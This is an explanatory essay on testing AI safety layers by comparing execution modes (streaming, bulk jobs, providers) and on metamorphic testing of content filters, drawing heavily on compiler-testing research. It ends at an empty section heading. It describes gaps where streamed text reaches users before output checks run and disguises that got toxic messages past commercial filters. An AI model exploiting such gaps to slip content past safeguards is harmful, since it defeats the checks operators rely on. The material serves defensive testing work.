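# Differential Testing of AI Safety Layers Across Streaming, Batching, Providers and Configurations

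## Safety layers, execution modes and the problem of knowing the right answer

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Companies that build products on one, such as a support assistant or a coding tool, usually surround it with checks that block some requests, redact parts of some answers and flag others for review. The model's developer has typically also trained it to decline certain requests, and a reply that does so is called a refusal. A product's safety layer is everything in it that can block, redact, refuse or flag. A guardrail is a separate check on inputs or outputs, plus the code that acts on the result.

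One request can pass through the same safety layer in several execution modes. The answer may reach the user whole or in pieces as the model writes it. The request may travel alone or in a file with thousands of others, and the company may switch to a cheaper vendor for the same model. Differential testing feeds one input to several comparable systems and treats any disagreement as a possible bug. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) described it as a way to find bugs in compilers, the programs that turn source code into something a machine can run. The systems can also be one product running in two modes, so a tester can check a safety layer by sending the same request down two routes and comparing what happens to it.

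### One request from input to delivery

Suppose a customer asks a bank's support assistant to summarize a disputed payment, and the model's draft answer includes another customer's e-mail address.

In many products, a request first reaches a gateway, a program that forwards requests from the application to model providers and often runs guardrails. A provider is any company that serves a model through its own interface, whether or not it trained the model. Which guardrails apply can depend on where the request goes. For example, Writer, which sells a platform for building AI agents, currently applies the guardrails in its API only to models from external providers. A bank that switched its assistant from an external model to one of Writer's own would lose those checks, even if the wording of its requests stayed the same.

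The input check comes next. Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models from many developers, has a fairly typical one. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guardrail evaluates the request against all configured policies in parallel. If it intervenes, the user gets a preset message and the service discards the model's work. An input check can also rewrite a request instead of rejecting it. NVIDIA's definition of an "input rail", quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers both and includes masking sensitive data as an example of rewriting. In Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, a gateway product, the result of masking an input depends on the provider behind the gateway. If one route masks an input and another does not, the model receives two different prompts, and the results are not directly comparable.

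Some checks are rules that match patterns, such as anything shaped like an e-mail address. Others are guardrail classifiers, models that sort text into categories instead of writing it. *guardscope* (2026) gives Llama Guard as an example of a classifier, alongside Presidio, which detects and redacts sensitive data, and NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for arranging checks around the model call. Microsoft runs both prompts and answers through an ensemble of classifiers that grade hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on a four-step scale from safe to high.

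If the request gets through, the model answers it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one. The temperature setting controls how random that pick is. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, and at higher settings it sometimes takes a less probable one. The provider may also have quantized the model, storing its numbers at lower precision to save memory and computing time, which makes it a slightly different model under the same name. Developers quantize guardrail classifiers too. In *OpenGuardrails*, Wang and Li (2025) compressed a guard model from 14 billion parameters to 3.3 billion, by their count, and kept over 98% of its benchmark accuracy, though that average doesn't show which individual verdicts changed.

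The output check then examines the answer, and Bedrock returns it unchanged, replaces it with the preset message or masks the sensitive part, in which case the bank's customer would read a summary with a tag such as {EMAIL} in place of the address. The timing of this check is probably the most consequential difference between the paths a request can take. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes two options in the company's guardrail library. By default, every check finishes before the user gets any output. With streaming on, text goes out immediately while the output checks run alongside, and OpenAI warns that violating content "may briefly appear" before a check fires. Vendors choose different defaults for streams. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming* describes a setting named `stream_first`, which is on by default and sends the user each chunk of text before the check runs on it. AWS's *Configure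 streaming response behavior to filter content* (2026) describes a default synchronous mode, which holds chunks back until the guardrail has processed them.

The effect of a failed check depends on the action configured for it. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists three actions: block, mask, and detect, which records the finding and lets the text through. The action can also depend on the execution mode. Portkey, another gateway company, can deny the response or retry the request when a complete response fails an output check. When the response is streamed, Portkey runs the checks after the stream has ended, when the bank's customer has already read the address, and only reports the results.

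Checks can also break down, for instance by timing out. When that happens, Redpanda's gateway rejects the request, which engineers call failing closed. A product that delivers the text anyway fails open, and the same product could fail closed in one mode and open in another.

### Three meanings of "batch"

Comparisons between execution modes soon run into the word "batch", which engineers use for at least three unrelated things.

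In streaming mode, the user receives pieces of the answer while the model is still generating the rest. The alternative is to finish the answer before sending any of it, which is "batch" mode in the data-processing sense but is more clearly called complete-response mode. A guardrail has different text to check in each mode. *FreoStream* (2026) defines the streamed check as a function that, at step *t*, takes the user's request and the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ and returns a judgement (safe or unsafe) and an action (continue or block). A check on the complete response has every token up to the last one, *y*_T. The same classifier can therefore give different verdicts in the two modes on an alarming sentence whose final clause reveals that it is a quotation from a crime novel.

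Providers also sell a "batch" service for bulk jobs, in which the customer submits many requests as one file and collects the answers later. OpenAI's *Batch API* accepts up to 50,000 requests per file at half the usual price and allows 24 hours for the results. Answers from a bulk job arrive complete, but the code that handles them may differ from the code that handles an ordinary complete response. TrueFoundry tells customers that its gateway cannot apply routing, retries or fallbacks to requests in a bulk job. In *Using responsible AI principles with Amazon Bedrock Batch Inference* (2024), an AWS tutorial reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub, the customer runs the guardrail over the output file as a separate step after the job finishes. A customer who forgot that step would have only the prompt's instructions and the model's own refusals to rely on. AWS's *Process multiple prompts with batch inference*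 rules out tool calling (letting the model invoke other programs) in these jobs, so requests that need it cannot be sent to AWS in bulk.

Server batching means computing several users' requests together on one chip to use the hardware better. Users don't ask for it and nothing in the answer reveals it, but it can change the answer. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order can depend on how many requests the server is handling at once. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason the same prompt can give different answers at temperature zero, when in theory the answer should always be the same. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) gives the same explanation for SGLang, a widely used serving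 program.

These meanings of "batch" are independent. A server could compute a streamed answer for one user in the same batch as a complete answer for another, and a customer who submits a bulk job does not learn the size of the server batches that processed it. Redpanda also uses "batches of text" for the pieces of a stream that its gateway holds back for checking, though "chunks" is less ambiguous.

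### The oracle problem

A tester who sends the bank customer's request through the product needs some way to tell whether the outcome is right. Software engineers call this an oracle, which Barr, Harman and colleagues define in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behaviour. The oracle problem is the difficulty of getting one. McKeeman called evaluating the result "the ugliest problem in testing", though he noted that program crashes are easy to judge because a crash is never the right answer.

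Most safety faults are hard to detect from the output alone. When a guardrail misses an e-mail address, the product returns a fluent answer and raises no error. When it blocks a harmless question, the user gets the same polite message that follows a correct block. Catching either fault requires a record of what should happen to that particular prompt, and most prompts have none. The right outcome also depends on the product. Microsoft lets customers of certain models adjust the filter settings separately for prompts and answers, so a sentence that should be blocked in one deployment may be acceptable in another.

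No general program can supply the right answer for every policy either. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves this for a model that can output any text of finite length. An error-free guard program, one that never lets a forbidden text through and never stops an allowed one, exists for exactly those policies where an algorithm can decide, for every text, whether it breaks the rules. A flawless automatic oracle for outputs would have to be such an algorithm. Some policies have one. For example, a few lines of code can check whether a text contains a sixteen-digit number. The theorem covers only what is possible in principle and does not estimate how often real guardrails err.

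A tester without an oracle can still detect some errors by comparing two execution modes. Barr and colleagues use the term pseudo-oracle for a second, independently produced version of a program. The tester runs both versions on an input *x* and accepts the result if *f*₁(*x*) = *f*₂(*x*). (Metamorphic relations, which specify how a known change to the input should affect the output, are another substitute for an oracle.) The same check can be applied to two modes instead of two programs, and nobody has to label the prompts beforehand. Suppose the policy requires one definite outcome for a request, deliver or stop, in every mode. If one mode delivers and the other stops, exactly one of them is wrong, but the tester can't tell which from the comparison. If both do the same thing, the tester can't tell whether both are right or both are wrong.

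Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. Agreement between modes is neither sound nor complete, because it accepts errors that both modes share and rejects outcomes that differ legitimately. McKeeman found legitimate differences between C compilers, which arise because the C standard leaves some choices to compiler writers.

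Shared errors are the more serious of these weaknesses, and old evidence suggests they are common. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide whether radar reflections warranted launching an interceptor. In 1984 they ran a million random tests on each program, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9% of them. But the programs failed together substantially more often than independent programs would have, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Two modes of one safety layer have much more in common than those programs did, usually including the model, the policy and the classifier. When only two outcomes are possible, the modes always agree if both are wrong. So if the classifier cannot recognise some phrasing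 of a dangerous request, both modes will probably miss it and the test will show no difference.

For a narrow enough policy, agreement can still serve as the standard of correctness. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) uses a guardrail's behaviour on buffered text as the specification and establishes that a streaming version is equivalent. The result is exact only for the declared policy, and a paraphrase that the policy does not cover gets past both versions.

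### Differences in the model and differences in the wrapper

A discrepancy is any observed difference between two modes, whether or not it turns out to be a fault. A flip is a discrepancy in which the safety outcome changes, for example from refusal to compliance. A flip can occur because the model wrote different text in the two modes, or because the wrapper (the code around the model) handled the same text differently.

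The visible result often does not show which of these happened. A user on Microsoft Q&A had switched off the content filters for a model on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and still received an apology and a refusal. The answer gave the model's built-in safety behaviour as the likely cause. With Anthropic's Claude models, a "refusal" can come from outside the model. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* gives "refusal" as the stop reason the API returns when a streaming classifier intervenes. A tester who only counted refusals would not distinguish between the two.

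Whether a difference comes from the safety layer or the model matters because the remedies differ. A gateway that skips the output check on streams will skip it every time, and an engineer can find the line of code or the setting responsible. A change in the model's text may come and go with the load on someone else's server. *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a framework for small language models, separates the safety layer from the model by design. Operators set rules and thresholds in their own configuration and can swap the model underneath. Every stage records an explicit decision, such as admit or reject for the input and release or block for the output. A tester can compare the records from two execution modes to look for the first stage at which the runs differed.

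The boundary is somewhat blurred because a guardrail classifier is itself a model. It may be quantized, and AWS automatically updates the models behind Bedrock's filters, so the same text can get different verdicts on different days even if the customer changes nothing. A replay test feeds one recorded answer through the safety layer in each mode, which removes variation from the main model but not from the classifier. In a live test, the main model generates a new answer each time, so both can vary.

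The central question is whether testers can systematically find faults in a safety layer by sending the same inputs down two routes and comparing the outcomes. Random variation, permitted differences and shared errors may leave too little to act on.

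## How differential testing works and what it has found in compilers

Engineers have long used differential testing on compilers. Some of these tests compare two modes of the same compiler, much as a tester might compare a streamed answer with a complete one. Most compilers optimize, which means they rewrite a program to run faster while giving the same results. If the rewriting goes wrong, the compiler may crash, or it may produce a program that runs normally but computes the wrong answer. The second kind of error, called a miscompilation, triggers no warning, just as a guardrail triggers none when it misses an e-mail address.

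### McKeeman's procedure

McKeeman developed his differential testing method at the computer company DIGITAL to replace human effort with computer time. First, a generator produces random C programs using a grammar, a set of rules for building C text, with a probability attached to each rule. Random text rarely gets past the first stage of a compiler, so McKeeman ranked test inputs in seven levels of quality.

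| Level | Test input | What happened at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random characters | One compiler crashed because a line was too long for its buffer |
| 2 | Valid words, separators and spaces | One compiler crashed on the number `1E1000` |
| 3 | Syntactically correct program | One compiler rejected `1==1==1`, which is legal C |
| 4 | Program with correct types | Some programs compiled and ran, giving the first interesting outputs to compare |
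| 5 | Program that obeys every rule a compiler can check in advance | Most programs ran, but many stopped early, typically on a division by zero |
| 6 | Program that also breaks no rule while running | The generator could not guarantee this, so McKeeman checked for it afterwards |
| 7 | Program built around a model supplied by the tester | Each program printed its variables before exiting, which made differences visible |

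Testing a safety layer only with prompts that trigger no guardrail is like testing a compiler with level 1 inputs. Every mode delivers every answer, so the comparison exercises almost none of the code that runs when a guardrail acts.

The second step is to run each test on every compiler. A master program copies the test to the machines and collects the results. A second program compares the results and sorts the failures into crashes, endless loops, abnormal endings and differing outputs. It discards a test if one of the comparison compilers crashes or loops, because the goal was not to find other companies' bugs.

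Some of the remaining differences are legitimate. For example, the C standard doesn't say what should happen if a program shifts a number by more bits than the number has, so two compilers can disagree and both be right. For every difference, McKeeman's system regenerated the program, replacing each arithmetic operator with a call to a function that checked whether the operation was legal. If it wasn't, the system discarded the test. McKeeman also had the programs print only a few digits of each fractional number, because he wasn't interested in rounding errors.

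The system then shrank the failing program. It tried 23 kinds of simplification, such as removing a statement or changing a constant to 1, and reran the test after each change. It kept the change if the failure persisted and undid it otherwise, stopping when a complete round of attempts left the program unchanged. This typically reduced 500 or 600 lines to a few, though it sometimes took more than 10,000 compilations. Finally, the system wrapped the short program in a script that recorded the compiler version, flags and platform and could rerun the test. A person looked through these scripts, removed duplicates and sent the rest to the developers. Duplicates were common because random testing keeps finding the same bug until somebody fixes it.

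DIGITAL found new bugs every day it used the method, though most were in the comparison compilers. One compiler treated the condition `if (1.1)` as false.

McKeeman also drew attention to the command-line flags, configuration files and environment variables that change how a program behaves, which he called "forgotten" inputs. His first test with randomly generated flags revealed a compiler that could not compile its own header files. An execution mode is this kind of input, so a tester who varies the prompts but not the streaming switch or guardrail settings leaves out the inputs that define the two routes.

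### Programs with only one legal meaning

McKeeman's system screened out only a small subset of the operations that C leaves undefined. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues set out to exclude all of them before testing. Their generator, Csmith, produces programs that have exactly one meaning under the C standard. The 1999 standard lists 191 undefined behaviours, which remove any guarantee about what the program does, and 52 unspecified ones, such as the order in which a function's arguments are evaluated, where the compiler may choose among several options.

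Csmith builds a program one fragment at a time. It generates each fragment from a randomly chosen grammar rule, then analyses whether the fragment is safe by tracking what each pointer may point to and which variables each expression may read or write. For example, if it generates `p + func()` and the function might change `p`, the result would depend on which operand is evaluated first, so Csmith discards the call and tries something else. When static analysis is not enough, it adds runtime checks, such as wrappers that prevent arithmetic overflow.

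Each program ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from its global variables. If the checksum changes when the tester switches compilers or optimization settings, at least one result is wrong. With three or more compilers, a majority vote identifies the one that is probably wrong. Some differences are still permitted, because C lets each compiler choose details such as how many bits an integer has. Yang and colleagues therefore sorted target machines into roughly three groups and compared results only within a group.

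Over three years, Csmith's developers reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams. They reported 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers they tested. The LLVM reports made up about 2% of all bug reports that project had received. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release. Every compiler in the study crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. In a week-long trial of five program generators, Csmith exposed 86 distinct crash errors and McKeeman's generator exposed 9. The trial counted only crashes, so it does not measure the benefit of generating programs with only one meaning, which matters most when a compiled program gives a wrong answer.

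Adding 10,000 Csmith programs to GCC's own test suite raised the share of compiler lines executed by less than half a percentage point. Many of the bugs Csmith found were therefore probably in code that the existing tests already ran, and appeared only under unusual combinations of features. Tests of a safety layer could likewise execute every line and still miss a fault that appears only when streaming and a masking rule are used together.

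CompCert is a verified compiler, meaning that its developers have mathematically proved that parts of it preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found six silent miscompilations in the unproved part that first processes the source code, and a problem caused by a missing limit in CompCert's formal description of one processor. But it found none of the optimizer bugs that turned up in every other compiler, and about six years of processor time produced no miscompilation in the development version of early 2011. This is good evidence of correctness, because the same kind of test kept finding bugs in the other compilers.

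### Testing one compiler against itself

A majority vote requires several compilers. Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, described a method in 2014 that needs only one. Two programs *P* and *Q* are equivalent modulo a set of inputs *I* if *P*(*i*) = *Q*(*i*) for every *i* in *I*. They may behave differently on any other input. The authors' tool, Orion, runs a program on the chosen inputs, notes which statements never execute, and randomly deletes some of them. The shortened program must still give the original results on those inputs, so if the compiled version doesn't, the compiler has made a mistake. (This is a metamorphic relation, and relations for ordinary text are harder to state.)

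Deleting code that doesn't run on a test input can expose a compiler bug because the compiler has to produce code for all possible inputs, including those that would reach the deleted statements. Orion once started with a program from GCC's test suite that every tested compiler handled correctly. After Orion removed some unexecuted statements, one function became short enough for Clang, LLVM's C compiler, to copy it into the code that called it. Two optimizations then interacted badly, and the compiled program failed to set up part of its data.

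In eleven months, Le and colleagues filed 195 reports. Developers confirmed 147 as separate bugs (79 in GCC and 68 in LLVM), marked 35 as duplicates, and did not reply to the other 13. Of the confirmed bugs, 95 were miscompilations, and developers had fixed 110 by March 2014. All but four of the reports came from altered Csmith programs, none of which had triggered a bug before alteration. Comparing a compiler with itself thus found many bugs that the Csmith campaign had missed, though it relied on Csmith to generate programs to alter.

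A simpler method is to compile the same program with one compiler at several optimization levels and compare the results. The levels range from `-O0`, which turns optimization off, to `-O3`, the most aggressive. A correct program with one meaning should give the same result at every level. This is the closest precedent for comparing execution modes, since the system and the input stay the same and only a setting changes.

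In *An Empirical Comparison of Compiler Testing Techniques* (2016), Chen, Hu and colleagues compared this technique with equivalence modulo inputs and with testing different compilers against each other. They ran each technique on GCC and on LLVM for 90 hours, starting from the same sequence of Csmith programs. When GCC and LLVM gave different results, the researchers used Intel's compiler to determine which was wrong.

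| Technique | Compilations per program | Programs tried on GCC | Bugs found in GCC and LLVM | Bugs no other technique found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One compiler at five optimization levels | 5 | 62,552 | 31 | 7 |
| Different compilers | 11 | 27,990 | 26 | 5 |
| Equivalence modulo inputs, with eight variants | 45 | 4,794 | 16 | 5 |

For each failing program, Chen and colleagues searched the compiler's later history for the change that corrected the failure, and counted each such change as one bug. Counting failing programs instead would have given a different picture. In a sample of five GCC bugs, 877 programs triggered one bug, while three others were triggered by one program each. A count of failing programs would also have ranked comparing compilers ahead of comparing optimization levels, by 1,223 to 1,008. Counting flips between execution modes can overstate the number of bugs in the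 same way, because one missing check on streamed answers could produce a thousand flips.

Comparing optimization levels was the best way to find optimization-related bugs. In GCC, it found every bug that comparing different compilers did, plus six more. Comparing different compilers was the only technique that found bugs unrelated to optimization, five in total and all in LLVM. The study defines a bug as optimization-related if comparing optimization levels can expose it, so by definition that technique could not find the others. The more informative result is that it could expose all but 5 of the 26 bugs found by comparing compilers.

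Equivalence modulo inputs found five bugs that the other methods missed in their 90 hours. Its advantage seems to have come from its test programs. All the bugs it found were optimization-related by the study's definition, so comparing optimization levels could have exposed them too, given the right programs.

Comparing optimization levels owed much of its lead to speed. When Chen and colleagues ran all three techniques on the same programs, comparing different compilers found 34 bugs, comparing optimization levels found 28, and equivalence modulo inputs found 16. For GCC alone, comparing compilers and comparing levels each found 18. In their statistical analysis, the number of programs a technique could test had a larger effect than the quality of the programs or the strength of the comparison. They recommended using all three techniques, starting with comparing optimization levels.

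They also found that higher optimization levels did not always expose more bugs. Some bugs appeared at a lower level and vanished at a higher one, perhaps because one optimization hid another's mistake. So a tester should try several settings, including intermediate ones. The study covered only one program generator and two compilers, in versions that were already old, so the exact ranking may not carry over to other systems. It does show that comparing a system with itself under different settings can be competitive with comparing it with a different system.

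### When separate versions make the same mistake

The main objection to all these techniques is that a comparison cannot detect a mistake that both sides make. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 student programs addressed a practice then current in safety-critical engineering, where teams wrote two versions of a program and took agreement between them as proof that the output was right. Some earlier experiments relied on the same assumption, so they could not have detected shared errors.

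To test for shared errors, Knight and Leveson calculated how often the programs would fail together by chance. If version *i* fails on a fraction *p*ᵢ of inputs, and the versions fail independently, the probability that none fails on a given input is *P*₀ = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ). The probability that exactly one fails, *P*₁, is *P*₀ times the sum of *p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ) over all versions. The probability that two or more fail together is 1 − *P*₀ − *P*₁. For the student programs, that gives about 127 cases in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), but Knight and Leveson observed 1,255.

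About half of the detected faults occurred in two or more programs. Four students, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not in a computer's limited precision. The shared faults occurred in programs from both universities, so having the same teachers doesn't explain the overlap.

AI systems that write code share some mistakes. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave coding agents the same specification and obtained 48 programs, in three languages, that passed an acceptance test. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language often made no difference, since in 81 of the 146 cross-language pairs where both programs had failures, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. The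 most common error was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs took a shortcut and computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, although one very bad program accounts for more than half of the 387. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs because two or more of their programs were wrong at once.

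Compilers seem to be an exception. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output for a Csmith program, and contrasted this with Knight and Leveson's result. They suggested that most compiler bugs occur while the compiler works on its internal version of the program, and that this version differs greatly between compilers.

The two findings also conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Knight and Leveson counted every input on which two programs failed, even if the wrong answers differed. Yang and colleagues looked for identical wrong answers. Because a checksum can be wrong in a vast number of ways, two compilers with unrelated bugs on the same program would almost certainly print different checksums, and the test would catch them. Two guardrails that can only deliver or stop content would give the same wrong answer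 whenever both failed, so the test would miss the error. Csmith also generates programs without ambiguities that two compilers could misread in the same way. Ron and colleagues traced a few of their shared errors to an unclear rule about angles, but Knight and Leveson did not think their specification was to blame for the ones they found.

Software that checks website certificates is a closer parallel to a guardrail, because its main output is a decision to accept or reject. Browsers and other programs do this check with libraries for TLS, the protocol behind secure web connections. *Using Frankencerts for Automated Adversarial Testing of Certificate Validation in SSL/TLS Implementations* (Brubaker, Jana and colleagues, 2014) cut 243,246 real certificates into parts and recombined them into 8,127,600 artificial ones. The libraries disagreed in 208 distinct ways, which the researchers traced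 by hand to 15 root causes. A few were harmless, in areas that the standard leaves open, but many were serious security holes. In the GnuTLS library, one function was meant to block a type of outdated certificate by clearing the flag that permitted it. But the function that checked certificates used a separate flag that forbade them, which the first function had not set, so the library accepted certificates it should have refused.

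These libraries did share errors. Four of the eight failed to check the field that says whether a certificate may be used to identify a server. Most also rejected a chain of certificates that the standard explicitly permits, and only GnuTLS applied the rule correctly. A majority vote would have marked GnuTLS as wrong. Brubaker and colleagues avoided this mistake by reading the source code behind each disagreement. When the only outcomes are accept or reject, a disagreement is a good reason to investigate, but a majority vote is a poor way to decide which outcome is correct.

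Two modes of one system are more likely to share errors than two compilers are. GCC and LLVM have different developers and internal designs, whereas GCC uses the same code to read and interpret the source program at `-O0` and `-O2`, so a mistake in that code affects both results equally. Yang and colleagues found 4 bugs in GCC and 19 in LLVM that appeared even with optimization switched off. Comparing optimization levels would miss any of these bugs that persisted in the same form at every level.

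In a safety layer, the streamed and complete modes differ mainly in the code that splits the answer into pieces, determines when the check runs and acts on the result. Comparing the modes is therefore most likely to find faults in that code or in how the classifier handles unfinished text. It would probably miss a gap in the shared classifier, just as it would miss a compiler's mistake in reading the source program.

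### What made the method work

Compiler testing benefited from conditions that other systems may lack, the first of which is determinism. Csmith and Orion both rely on a correct program giving the same output every time, so a single disagreement shows that something is wrong. A language model's answer can change with the load on a server, so a single disagreement is much weaker evidence of a fault.

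The method also needs a specification strict enough to determine when two results must match. Csmith's developers could work from the exceptions listed in the C standard. Rigger and Su (2020) explain in *Detecting Optimization Bugs in Database Engines via Non-Optimizing Reference Engine Construction* that database engines are harder to compare. Most popular engines use the query language SQL, but they share only a small core of it, and even common operations differ subtly. The developers of CockroachDB could not use PostgreSQL, the engine closest to theirs, as a standard of correctness.

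Rigger and Su's solution was to compare each database engine with itself. Their method starts with a query for all rows that meet some condition, which the engine will answer with a shortcut if it can. It then rewrites the query so that the engine must evaluate the condition as true or false on every row. The number of rows from the first query should equal the number of true results from the second. In one test on SQLite, a table held the single value −1. A search for values beginning with a minus sign returned no rows, but the rewritten query evaluated the same condition as true for that row.

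In five months, this work found 159 new bugs in four widely used databases, and developers fixed 141 of them. The comparison itself revealed 51 optimization bugs, about a third of the total. The rest were crashes, failed internal checks and unexpected errors.

Self-comparison removes most of the permitted differences, because both runs follow the same rules, but it hides more of the shared errors. For safety layers, this favours comparing two modes of one product over two providers, whose policies may legitimately differ, at least when the aim is to find disagreements that are clearly faults.

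Differential testing of compilers is also cheap. Yang and colleagues estimated that each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines. In one experiment, they compiled a million random programs with many versions of GCC and LLVM in about a week and a half on 20 machines. Testing a safety layer live requires paying for a model's answer in every mode and waiting for it. A replay test, which reuses a recorded answer, avoids most of that expense and brings the cost closer to that of compiler testing.

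Finally, differential testing depends on developers fixing the bugs it finds, because common bugs get in the way of finding rare ones. Yang and colleagues needed the common bugs fixed quickly, and LLVM's developers often fixed them within hours. Makers of commercial compilers were unenthusiastic about the reports, and the researchers mostly reported a few bugs to each and moved on. Le and colleagues stopped testing Intel's compiler because they had no direct contact with its developers.

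Developers at McKeeman's own company who had a backlog of customer complaints did not want differential testing to add to it, and they objected that "nobody would do that" when they saw the strange programs it produced. McKeeman thought they had a point, and quoted the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare: "You cannot fix an infinite number of bugs one at a time." He concluded that differential testing suits software with few known bugs, and is pointless if the developers cannot or will not use the results. Someone testing a provider's safety layer from outside is in much the same position as the researchers who tested commercial compilers. The tester can show that two modes disagree but depends on the provider to find the cause and fix it.

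## Metamorphic testing of content filters and language models

In metamorphic testing, the tester usually changes the input in a known way, runs the same program again and checks whether the output has changed, or stayed the same, as it should. Most of the compiler tests instead kept the input fixed and changed the compiler or its settings. T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed metamorphic testing in 1998 to get around the oracle problem, as Terragni recounts in *From Untestable to Testable* (2026). The technique suits content filters and language models because few of their inputs have a known right answer.

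### Relations between outputs

For example, the square of 7,391.4 must equal the square of −7,391.4. If a squaring program returns different results for the two numbers, the tester knows it has a fault without working out either square.

The rule that connects the two results is a metamorphic relation. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define it as an implication. For a program *f* and two or more inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ:

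*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), …, *f*(*x*ₙ))

The tester starts with a source input, *x*₁, and transforms it into a follow-up input, *x*₂. The test uses an input relation, *R*ᵢ, and an output relation, *R*ₒ. For a program *f* that squares its input, *R*ᵢ is *x*₂ = −*x*₁ and *R*ₒ is *f*(*x*₁) = *f*(*x*₂). The program fails the test if *R*ᵢ holds and *R*ₒ does not.

For a moderation filter, the source input could be an abusive message, and the follow-up could be the same message with an unrelated, harmless sentence added at the end. The output relation is again equality, because the longer message is still abusive. If the filter blocks the first message and passes the second, it has made a mistake.

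Other output relations require the outputs to differ or to move in a known direction. For instance, making a filter stricter should never let more messages through. Every relation must be a necessary property of the program, one that a correct program never violates, as Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a survey of 93 studies.

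Comparing two execution modes fits the same definition. Cho and colleagues treat a language model's input as a pair, the text to be processed and the instructions for processing it, and their transformations change only the text. A tester of a safety layer can likewise treat the input as a pair (*q*, *m*), where *q* is the request and *m* is the configuration, including the streaming switch and the choice of provider. The transformation replaces *m* with another configuration *m*′ and leaves *q* alone. The expected relation is

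*s*(*f*(*q*, *m*)) = *s*(*f*(*q*, *m*′))

where *s* picks out the safety outcome, such as delivered, masked or blocked. So differential testing of one product in two modes is the special case of metamorphic testing in which the transformation acts on the configuration. The settings in *m* are what McKeeman called "forgotten" inputs.

### Filters for text, images and sound

Software that screens social media posts does much the same job as a guardrail. In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested commercial text filters from Google, Baidu and Huawei. They first examined 2,000 real messages in English and Chinese to learn how people try to get past filters. Annotators judged 1,476 of the messages toxic, which covered abuse, pornography and malicious advertising, and concluded that the writers had deliberately disguised 121 of those.

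The researchers used these disguises to derive eleven metamorphic relations in three families: changes to individual characters, changes to whole words, and harmless text placed around a message. All eleven had the same output relation. If a filter labelled the original message toxic, it should label the altered one toxic too.

Two later projects extended the method. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) turned toxic text into images and tested five commercial services. The source input is text and the follow-up is an image, so the two may pass through different parts of a service. Of these studies, it is the closest to a comparison of routes, although it also altered how the text looked. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) altered the sound or pronunciation of recordings. Most audio services seem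 to transcribe speech and then filter the transcript, so some of the errors may come from the transcription.

| Medium | Real examples examined | Relations | Highest error-finding rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 2,000 messages | 11 | Google 83.9%, Huawei 82.5%, Baidu 51% |
| Images of text | 5,000 images | 21 | Up to 100% across services from Google, Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent and one research model |
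| Audio | 2,000 clips | 14 | Tencent 51.1%, Gladia 38.6%, Baidu 35.1%, AssemblyAI 18.3%, Nextdata 16.7% |

The error-finding rate is the number of test cases that the filter misclassifies, divided by the number generated. Google's 83.9% is the share of altered messages that got past its filter when one of the eleven relations was applied to abusive messages the filter had caught. It is not the share of all abuse that the filter misses. Other relations had rates as low as 19.4% on the same kind of message.

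The rate on ordinary traffic would differ because every test case contains a disguise, whereas writers had disguised only about 8% of the toxic messages in the initial sample. Ordinary traffic is also mostly harmless messages, and the error-finding rate does not measure how many of those a filter wrongly blocks.

The choice of source inputs can also affect error-finding rates. Wang and colleagues were looking for errors caused by the alteration, so they discarded any toxic text that a filter had missed in its original form. Google's filter had caught 1,306 of 1,633 abusive messages but only 168 of 537 pornographic ones. Its error-finding rates were lower for pornography on most relations, and the researchers concluded that it handled pornography much better than abuse, even though it had missed more than two-thirds of the unaltered pornographic messages. A filter that catches only the most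 blatant cases could easily get a low error-finding rate, because those are probably the hardest to disguise.

The researchers retrained an abuse detector they had built, adding 300 of the missed cases to its training data. Its error-finding rates had ranged from 12% to 81.4% before retraining, and none was above 5.9% afterward. They measured the improvement with the same relations that had produced the new training data, so the detector might still be vulnerable to other disguises.

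### Half a million tests of language models

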